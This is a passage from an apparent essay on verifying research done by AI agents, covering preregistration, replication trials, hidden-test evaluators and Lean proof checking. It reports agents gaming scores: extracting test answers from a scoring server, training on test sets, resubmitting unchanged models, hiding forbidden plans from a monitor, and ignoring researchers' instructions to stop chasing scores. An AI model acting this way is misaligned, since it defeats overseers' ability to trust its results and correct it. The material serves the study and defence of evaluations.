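AI agents also depart from their plans. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex study whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with a shared dataset. Each agent did 20 separate runs and wrote down a research design at the start of each. Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as it had planned and exceeded its plan in every run. Codex kept to its plan on average, though individual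 runs varied widely. A sample of the human teams ran 1.8 times as many as planned. Extra analyses can be useful checks, but they also give the author more results to choose from.

The same study suggests that a plan should specify how to turn the numbers into a conclusion. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select supportive results, the share rose to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed. Claude Code had mostly left out the rule for deciding what the estimates implied. A checker who looked only at the estimates would have missed the bias. If the registered plan includes the rule, a program can apply it instead of the agent.

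Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI models need preregistration even more than experiments on people, because each extra variant takes seconds and costs pennies. To illustrate this, she tested whether language models show anchoring, a human bias in which an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that showed the bias and presented it as a robust finding. In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore give the exact model version, the full prompts, the rule for handling refusals, and a history of every prompt and model they tried beforehand.

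Preregistration is less reliable with an AI agent because the agent may have run the study before registering its plan. A psychologist can't easily run a whole study in secret first, but an agent might do so in ten minutes. The developer can prevent this by withholding computing power until the agent has filed its plan, or detect it from a log that the agent can't edit.

### How well AI agents replicate research

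If agents could replicate studies reliably, the four-year delays of the cancer project would matter much less. The largest trial of AI help with a related task, rerunning published analyses, was discouraging, but it used models from 2024. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a social science paper with the original data and code, and to look for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT freely, and the AI-led teams could not read the paper, data or code themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

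| | Human only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

Most worryingly, teams that could use ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams that could not, even though the two groups reproduced the results about equally well. The teams with ChatGPT may have relied on it to spot problems that they would otherwise have found themselves. Overall, the average team missed about 85% of the errors that the organisers already knew about.

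Agents have since become much better at running other people's code. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that agents have saturated CORE-Bench, a test of this skill. When Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the original code for a published immigration study, both Claude Code and Codex matched all of the study's coefficients.

Rebuilding an analysis from a description is harder. Given the methods but not the code, the agents almost never matched the same study's figures exactly. They agreed with the paper on direction and significance for 69% of the coefficients (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). Most of the errors that Alizadeh and colleagues inspected came from details the paper left out, such as how it handled a value that marked missing income data. So a mismatch in a rebuilt experiment may mean only that the original description was incomplete.

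*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage et al., 2026) tests agents on replication with new data. It uses 39 studies that human teams had already tried to replicate for SCORE, 20 successfully and 19 unsuccessfully. An agent had to extract the claim from the paper, search for suitable new data, write a plan, run the analysis and decide whether the claim held up. The researchers gave the agent the right data for the later stages, whatever its search had found, so that one mistake would not ruin everything after it.

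The best agent, running on GPT-5, reached the same conclusion as the human team in 77% of cases. It scored 95 out of 100 for running the analysis but was poor at finding data. In cases that required a search, it found all of the human team's sources only 16% of the time. It also agreed with the humans less often when it had to write the code itself.

In another part of SCORE, people who only forecast whether findings would replicate were right 76% or 78% of the time, depending on the method, which makes the 77% figure less impressive. The forecasters judged a different set of claims, so the comparison is rough, but an agent that has the data and the human team's code should do better than an informed guess. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a newer model might do better.

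Finding data is less of an obstacle in alignment research, where a replicator can usually generate new data by running a model. The closest evidence comes from *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), which describes tasks built from 100 papers on machine learning and its scientific uses. Each task asks an agent to recreate results figures that were removed from a paper. The report suggests that agents find this difficult because developers have trained them heavily on well-specified problems, while a replicator must explore to work out what a paper left out.

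AI agents may already be more consistent than people on some analytical tasks. A study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) gave both groups the same causal inference problems. Their median estimates were similar, but the humans produced more extreme estimates. AI reviewers ranked the agents' work above the humans', though this is weak evidence of quality because the reviewers were also AI models.

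### What carries over to AI research

An AI developer can avoid most of the obstacles that stopped the cancer biologists. The developer can keep the complete code, the model weights and every prompt, so nobody has to ask a former colleague for missing details. An agent may be able to complete in days a replication that would take a laboratory years, although experiments that train large models will remain expensive.

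Complete logs also let a checker correct for selective reporting, which human scientists can only reduce with preregistration. If the log shows that an agent tried 20 variants, the checker can ask for stronger evidence for the best one. Requiring a p-value below 0.0025 instead of 0.05 brings the overall false-positive rate back to about 5%. This correction assumes that the log contains everything that influenced the choice, but an agent may look at the data and drop an idea without running a test, which a count of tests would miss.

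Gunsilius and colleagues deal with such hidden choices by resetting the agent and letting it choose again, which is impossible with a human researcher. They take many smaller random samples of the original data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They divide the samples into those where the result looks at least as good as the original and those where it looks worse. A fresh copy of the agent then receives each sample with the original prompt. If it picks the same analysis mostly when the result looks good, the original p-value was too flattering. The corrected value is:

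corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is how often the agent picks the analysis again on the favourable samples, and b is how often it does so on the others. If p is 0.02, a is 75% and b is 25%, the corrected value is 0.015 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.058, and the finding is no longer significant. If the agent ignored the results, a and b would be equal and the p-value would not change.

In simulations, this reduced the rate of false findings to near 5%. The agents' own attempts to correct for their searching did not fix the problem. In one test on real data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. The method needs many extra runs, and it works only if the agent tends to return to the same analysis. It also assumes that the agent accurately reports what it did, so it does not protect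 against fabrication.

Some of the protections in human science depend on people having colleagues and careers. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist, invented data for at least 55 papers, and he often gave his co-authors finished datasets that he said he had collected himself. Reviewers and journals missed the fraud for years. Three junior researchers at his university exposed it in 2011 after noticing inconsistencies in his results. An AI agent has no reputation to lose, and it has no colleagues who see its work every day unless the developer assigns other systems or people to watch it.

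Independence is harder to replace. Two laboratories are unlikely to make the same mistake because they have different equipment, habits and interests, but two copies of one model may well do so. In the example with 20 variants, two replications raised the PPV to about 98%. Suppose that 50 of the 640 or so false findings came from a bug that every copy of the model would repeat. All 50 would pass both replications alongside the 64 true findings. The PPV would then be only about 55%, and further replications by the same model would not help.

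A developer can have a different company's model do the replication, but the two companies' models may still share habits. The agents in the immigration study used varied methods, and Codex's runs differed from one another about as much as the human teams did. Yet when Claude Code and Codex combined several survey questions into a single measure of support for social policy, both got results that differed from the humans' in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues think the two agents tended to build the measure from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

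## Scoring research against hidden tests

A developer can also ignore the agent's report and measure what the research produced, which in the invented paper about deception is a trained model. The agent hands the model to a separate program, the evaluator, which runs it on questions the agent has never seen. The evaluator uses none of the agent's numbers, so if the training job crashed and the agent made up the figure of 15%, the evaluator will still measure a deception rate of about 30%. It will also get close to the true rate if the agent copied the number from the wrong run or wrote a faulty scoring script.

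The test has to be hidden because agents will sometimes train on it if they can. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave coding agents ten hours on one GPU to turn a raw language model into one that does well on a chosen benchmark. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), the agents received an evaluation file that scored their model on the test set. Some agents trained on the test set, and some downloaded a model that its developer had already tuned instead of training their own.

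Hiding the test would make it much harder for an agent to cheat by using the test questions, but it wouldn't stop the agent from submitting a model that someone else had tuned. The best agent in *PostTrainBench* scored 23.2%, while the official tuned models scored 51.1%, so an agent could more than double its score by downloading one, even on questions it had never seen. Someone still has to check where the submitted model came from.

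### The weak-to-strong experiment

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which describes an experiment built around a hidden test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR), introduced earlier. The ceiling for PGR here was the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct answers.

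The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces. An agent sent its predictions for the test items to a remote server, which returned the PGR.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 each.

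Many of the agents' ideas were simple. One method first trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. A stranger method kept only the examples whose labels best fitted the patterns in the strong model's internal representations, and scored 0.75.

The comparison with the humans is not very fair, because the humans tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had much more time. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the highest of many scores on the same test. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

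### Gaining score without solving the problem

The agents found several ways to raise the PGR without learning from a weak teacher. In the maths task, the strong model had to judge whether answers were correct. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it had the model accept that answer and ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs against their own tests to see which worked. They also found a way to group the programs by the AI model that had written them, and worked out which groups contained more errors.

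Other tricks exploited the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction and resubmitting. Suppose the test has 1,000 items, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. If the new prediction is right, accuracy rises by 0.1 percentage points and the PGR rises by 0.1 ÷ 20, or 0.005. If it is wrong, the PGR falls by the same amount. Either way, the agent learns the correct answer. Agents did this for the five items they were least sure about, which would add at most 0.025 to the PGR in this example, so the trick makes little difference unless an agent repeats it many times.

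Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. A cap of about ten submissions over hundreds of hours suppressed the tricks, but no practical cap helped much because the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the gamed entries, and it recommends that people inspect the agents' methods as well as their results.

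Wen and colleagues had also included test data that was harder or came from a different source, to catch methods that worked only on familiar data. This data did not catch the shortcuts in maths and coding, presumably because the most common answer to a harder problem is usually right too.

Some of these tricks were possible only because the agents submitted predictions. An agent needs the test items to make predictions, and once it has them it can work out the answers by any method. If it has to submit a trained model instead, the evaluator can keep the items hidden, so the agent can't run the test programs or change its prediction for one chosen item.

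### Transfer to other data and models

The best evidence that the agents found something useful comes from data they had not optimised for. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best chat methods to maths and coding, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse on coding. That method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

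Wen and colleagues used one of the methods to train Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The result therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would work at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of reading the base model's preferences was too simple, but they also think the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

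### The study of ten alignment failures

Anthropic's August 2026 study closed several of these loopholes. Chen and colleagues (not the team that built FabScore) chose ten failures with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's beliefs), and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the text a model is processing). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small open model to fail less often. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

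The agents submitted trained models, and a separate evaluator ran each one on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score toward a perfect score. A method that cut deceptive answers from 30% to 15% would close half the gap.

The evaluator combined these results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40% (the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1). If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, its overall score is zero, so an agent gains little by specialising.

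Agents can produce methods that specialise to the benchmark they are scored on. When Chen and colleagues scored one team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −12% on a third, where the training made the model worse.

The agents knew which benchmarks counted towards their score, but they never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also held back one more benchmark for each failure, in files that the operating system prevented the agents from reading. Before any training began, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code for each method and rejected any that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator would score only the exact code that this copy had approved. This kind of check could also catch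 an agent that planned to download a tuned model.

Each agent also had to write a short paper before training, describing its method and why it might work. The system froze the text and later posted it beside the score. A second monitor rejected papers that did not match the code or left out an important detail. Freezing the text, like preregistration, stops an agent from rewriting its rationale to suit the result. Someone could still choose the best of 150 papers, but the other 149 remain on record.

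Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The improvements held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

They also ran behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool that uses one model to test another in conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for up to five turns and rated its worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison.

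For a human baseline, 28 researchers with AI safety experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, or about four per failure. They had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because only the agents could learn from their results. They also note that the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards.

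A monitor read the transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues did not report it as a winning method.

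The true rate of cheating may be higher than 2.4%, which counts only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since this model's attempts to cheat still tend to show up in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent that tried harder to raise its score could manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scoring.

The study's check for damage to the models' other abilities was weak. A model generally failed only if its score on a capability benchmark fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The study also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

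### How much luck adds to the best score

Resubmitting the same model can improve its score by luck, just as picking the lowest of 20 runs made a useless method look effective. An honest team that tries many methods and reports the best one benefits from the same kind of luck.

Suppose 150 methods are all useless, so every model they produce has a true deception rate of 30%. The evaluator tests each model on 200 questions, about the average for a benchmark in the August study. The measured rate varies by chance, with a standard error of

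√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give the formula for the average luck of the best of n independent scores that follow a bell curve, measured in standard errors:

E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a score falls below x. The integral averages over every possible winning score, weighting each by the chance that one method gets it and the other n − 1 do worse. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the results, and for 150 methods the answer is 2.65. So the best of the 150 useless methods will appear to have a deception rate 2.65 × 3.2, or about 8.6 points, below the truth, and the agent could report it as a fall from 30% to 21.4%.

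The error in the best score grows slowly with the number of attempts. DasGupta and colleagues give 2.25 standard errors for 50 attempts and 3.04 for 500. Enlarging the test helps more than limiting the number of attempts, because quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error, and the error in the best score with it.

This example probably exaggerates how much luck contributed to the August results. A method had to do well on several benchmarks, and it is harder to be lucky on all of them. The models also answered the same questions, so an unusually easy set would have helped all of them, not just the winner. Luck of this size could not explain the result of the best deception method, which closed 82% of the gap. Luck matters more when an agent has to choose between methods with similar scores.

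Companies have benefited from the same effect. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between their answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, which inflated their rankings.

### Using up a fresh test

A new set of questions removes the bias if the team uses it only to score the winning method. That method was lucky on the first 200 questions, but the luck doesn't carry over to 200 new ones. Its score on new questions will average 30%, though any single measurement has a standard error of 3.2 points.

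If the team is disappointed and tries its second-best method on the new questions, then its third, it is selecting for luck again. The table shows the average best score the team would report from these questions if all its methods were equally useless.

| Methods tried on the fresh test | Luck of the best, in standard errors | Reported deception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 27.3% |
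| 5 | 1.16 | 26.2% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 25.0% |
| 150 | 2.65 | 21.4% |

After 150 methods have been tested on it, the fresh test is as biased as the original. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then evaluating the chosen method with the Petri audits, which had played no part in the selection. For the hidden benchmark, they reported the score of the method that had already ranked first on the other benchmarks.

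A small project can do the same by splitting its questions into two sets. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol to restore the safety of a model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its attempts on 338 questions any number of times. The researchers held back another 337 to score its one final candidate.

An agent also learns from each score and uses it to design the next method, a problem the table leaves out. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains that this feedback makes the model depend on the test data, so ordinary confidence intervals no longer apply.

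The evaluator can slow this down by revealing less. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. An agent that changed one prediction out of 1,000 would usually learn nothing about the correct answer. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that a more aggressive attack could still overfit this leaderboard when the test was small, and that adding random noise to the released scores gave better protection. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a system that also adds noise and stops answering once the user has used up a fixed budget.

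These methods limit what an agent can learn from its scores. They would not have stopped the agents in the April experiment from picking the most common maths answer, because that shortcut was in the data.

Running a hidden test takes little effort compared with reading 150 papers, but making a good one takes human work. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. Each test loses some of its value whenever someone uses it to choose a method, so a developer whose agents produce more research will need more new tests. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations.

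### When agents chase the score

A hidden test can also affect what kind of research the agents do. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, studied this in three projects. In a typical run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. The system scored each submission on a hidden test and posted the result to a shared leaderboard.

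To find out what the agents were trying to do, the team copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and questioned the copy. Another model then rated how well the agent's goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted. An agent could lie in these interviews, so its answers are weak evidence on their own.

The first project was to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing member. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor and that another had skipped the public test to optimise directly for the hidden one. A third had decided that the hidden score was mostly noise and had made more than ten nearly identical submissions, hoping for a lucky result. None of this did much damage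 to the run, but it was not visible in the rising scores.

In the second project, the agents tried to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then built harder tests of their own and used them to develop a backdoor that ordinary further training did not remove. The researchers considered this by far their most successful run, and agents in a second run did much the same. They think the agents could pursue the purpose of the task because the score could go no higher. But because the score was already at its maximum, the researchers had to judge the work themselves, and the agents' descriptions of it had become very hard to understand.

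The third project went worst. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers, and a language model graded the results. The agents soon worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text in the hope of a higher grade. After about 150 submissions, the post had hardly changed. When the researchers running the project told the agents to do proper research, the agents kept following the original instruction to maximise the score.

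A second run with a different Claude model and no interventions ended much the same way. One agent began collecting useful data after a restart cleared its memory of the contest, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place. The researchers acknowledge that fixing the post's conclusion in advance may have encouraged this behaviour.

These are only three projects by one team, but the August study found the same behaviour under much stricter rules. An evaluator could remove most of the incentive by returning the old score for an unchanged submission, or by averaging all of that submission's scores. Near-duplicates are harder to handle because small changes are also a normal part of research.

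### What an earned score leaves open

If the evaluator is secure and the team has used the test only once, the score is good evidence that the submitted model does well on that kind of test. It doesn't show that the model is better aligned, and the August study gives some reasons to doubt that it is.

The best method against deception closed 82% of the gap on the scored benchmarks but did less well in the audits, where Petri rates behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The untrained model averaged 7.5, and the method selected for testing lowered this to about 5.7, only 28% of the way to the best possible rating. A method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. The rating for prompt injection improved much more, from 8.7 to 2.1, but a mid-leaderboard method again did nearly as well, at 2.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they can't say whether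 the benefit levels off as benchmark scores rise. Still, raising a good benchmark score to an excellent one may improve the audit rating very little.

A model can also look safer by becoming less useful. In another part of the study, agents trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reduce ten failures at once, and the audits provided the score. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 submissions, 69 of them at least partly because the model refused too many harmless requests. One of these had the highest safety score of the run, 48, while the best accepted submission scored 22. They had expected this trick and measured refusals from the start, but their checks would have missed a side effect that nobody thought to measure.

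The same problem affects the most ambitious result in the study. In about 60 hours, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 until it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent tried more than 50 solutions and chose between them by their Petri scores, so Petri was no longer an independent test. A different kind of audit that the agent had never optimised for would better show how much safer the model had become.

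## Checking proofs by machine

A theorem covers every case it describes, including cases nobody has tried, while a hidden test covers only the questions in it. A proof could therefore support a claim that no number of transcripts can establish, such as that a model will never do something. The invented paper about deception included a theorem about why its training method works. A mathematician would have to follow every step of a proof in English, but a program could check the steps if the agent wrote the proof for a proof assistant.

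Lean is the proof assistant that mathematicians use most, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Its shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that later proofs can build on.

### From a claim to a checked proof

Suppose an agent claims that if a monitor flags every harmful action, then any action it doesn't flag is harmless. In Lean, the claim and its proof could look like this:

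```
theorem unflagged_is_harmless {Action : Type}
    (Harmful Flagged : Action → Prop)
    (h : ∀ a, Harmful a → Flagged a) :
    ∀ a, ¬ Flagged a → ¬ Harmful a :=
  fun a notFlagged harmful => notFlagged (h a harmful)
```

The first two lines name the theorem and introduce a collection of actions and two properties an action can have. The third line is an assumption, labelled `h`, that for every action `a`, if `a` is harmful, then the monitor flags it. The fourth line is the conclusion, in which ¬ means "not". Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement, and the last line is the proof.

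Lean treats a proof as a program. "Not flagged" is a function that turns any evidence of a flag into a contradiction. The proof starts with an action, evidence that the monitor did not flag it, and supposed evidence that it is harmful. It uses `h` to turn the evidence of harm into evidence of a flag, then passes that evidence to `notFlagged`, which produces the contradiction.

Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each piece of the proof is the kind the next piece requires. If the agent had tried to apply `h` to `notFlagged`, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because `h` requires evidence of harm.

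Agents write longer proofs using search programs and other tools, and nobody has to trust any of these. *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. This suits a generator that fabricates, because the kernel will reject an invented step however plausible it looks.

The theorem assumes in `h` that the monitor flags every harmful action. It doesn't show that any real monitor does this, and a hurried reader could easily mistake the checked theorem for evidence that the monitor works.

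### What acceptance leaves open

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the definitions and axioms that the proof relies on. The official guide to Lean describes several ways an accepted proof can still mislead, and groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. Anyone checking a proof has to look for at least three problems besides a wrong statement.

- Unfinished steps. An author can write `sorry` in place of a proof and fill it in later. Lean warns about this in the file where it happens, but a theorem that relies on an unfinished result in another file can still look complete.
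- Extra axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and a bad one ruins everything built on it. In an example from the documentation for Lean, an author declares a false statement as an axiom and then proves that 2 = 5. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem takes for granted, including unfinished steps. A normal list contains only Lean's three standard axioms.
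- The build environment. A Lean file can run arbitrary code while the computer compiles it, so a hostile file could tamper with the check itself.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, which in the guide include "unaligned AI". The user first writes the statement, without a proof, in a trusted file. Comparator then compiles the agent's files in a sandbox and checks that the agent's statement matches the trusted one, including every definition it depends on. Finally, it takes the proof out of the sandbox and can pass it to several independently written kernels.

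Checking a proof with several kernels is useful because any one of them can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, and an outdated version of the main independent kernel accepted it because of a different bug. Lean's creator reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a small example of the bug.

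Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that second kernels were worth the trouble and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. Two days later de Moura described several. A security-focused AI from OpenAI had helped the team find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent kernel caught all of them. The team found these mistakes by searching for them, not through false proofs in circulation, but they are good evidence that the two kernels mostly have different bugs.

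### A theorem that is true and empty

Comparator can't check whether the trusted file contains the right statement. Suppose an agent defines a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each situation) as safe if its safety margin is never negative. The margin is the permitted level of harm minus the harm the action does.

```
def SafePolicy {State Action : Type}
    (harm : State → Action → Nat) (limit : Nat)
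    (policy : State → Action) : Prop :=
  ∀ s, limit - harm s (policy s) ≥ 0
```

This looks reasonable, but `Nat` is Lean's type for the whole numbers from zero up. It has no negative numbers, so when a subtraction would go below zero, Lean returns zero. With a limit of 10 and an action that does 1,000 units of harm, the margin is 10 − 1,000 = 0, and the policy counts as safe. The agent can now prove an impressive theorem in one line:

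```
theorem policy_is_safe {State Action : Type}
    (harm : State → Action → Nat) (limit : Nat)
    (policy : State → Action) : SafePolicy harm limit policy :=
  fun _ => Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof uses only the fact that no natural number is below zero. It has no unfinished steps or extra axioms, so every kernel should accept it. The theorem is true of every policy, including one that always picks the most harmful action. Replacing the last line of the definition with `harm s (policy s) ≤ limit` would fix the definition, and the agent would then have to prove something about the policy.

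Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built the same flaw into a formal version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. His version used a subtraction that stops at zero where it should have required the primes' sum to equal the even number, so the primes 3 and 3 worked for every even number from 6 up. All six kernel checks accepted the proof. When he tested 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 gave the right total for only one of them.

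An impossible assumption can also make a theorem vacuous. For example, an agent might prove that a policy is safe if it always takes the same action in a given situation and also sometimes takes each of the other available actions. The proof would be valid, but no policy with more than one available action can meet both conditions. Listing the axioms won't reveal this, because the assumption is part of the theorem's statement.

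A checker can test a definition by trying to prove things that ought to follow from it. If `SafePolicy` is defined correctly, it should be possible to prove that a policy that does 1,000 units of harm is unsafe when the limit is 10. That proof is impossible here, which should prompt someone to re-examine the definition.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Until recently, people had to translate proofs into a formal language by hand. Hales estimated that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a complete Lean proof that Claude wrote in 11 days, largely on its own. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude proved 29,500 intermediate theorems along the way.

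Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had a five-year grant to work on a formal proof of the same theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator on it. The code passed, as he reported on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Buzzard had already been 99.9% sure of the published proof, so he learned almost nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem from the result. He was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of existing mathematics in so little time.

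Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups turned up mistakes. Groups describe symmetry mathematically, and the classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which finished the formal proof in 24 days.

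Most of the errors the project exposed were minor, but a published argument for one key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, was wrong. The theorem is true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it with a different argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Unlike a human reader, a kernel can't accept a step because the experts do.

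The other large results came from OpenAI, which in October released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did, as Buzzard notes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A finished formal proof would have caught the error, because the kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

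TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI published something on roughly 9% of them. A formal proof is no weaker for having come after thousands of failures, though that much selection would be a reason for suspicion in an experimental field. The selection does matter for the manuscripts without code, because an error that survives the model's own checks is likely to be hard to see.

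In September OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a Lean version. Hales lists the result as blow-up with forcing, meaning that a solution can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published claim is narrower than the announcement suggested. OpenAI said it would not claim the Millennium Prize.

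Experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct for not crediting earlier work in results it released with Lean proofs in August, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates. A proof assistant cannot check who had an idea first, so a paper with a valid formal proof still needs its citations checked.

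### How often the formal statement misses the claim

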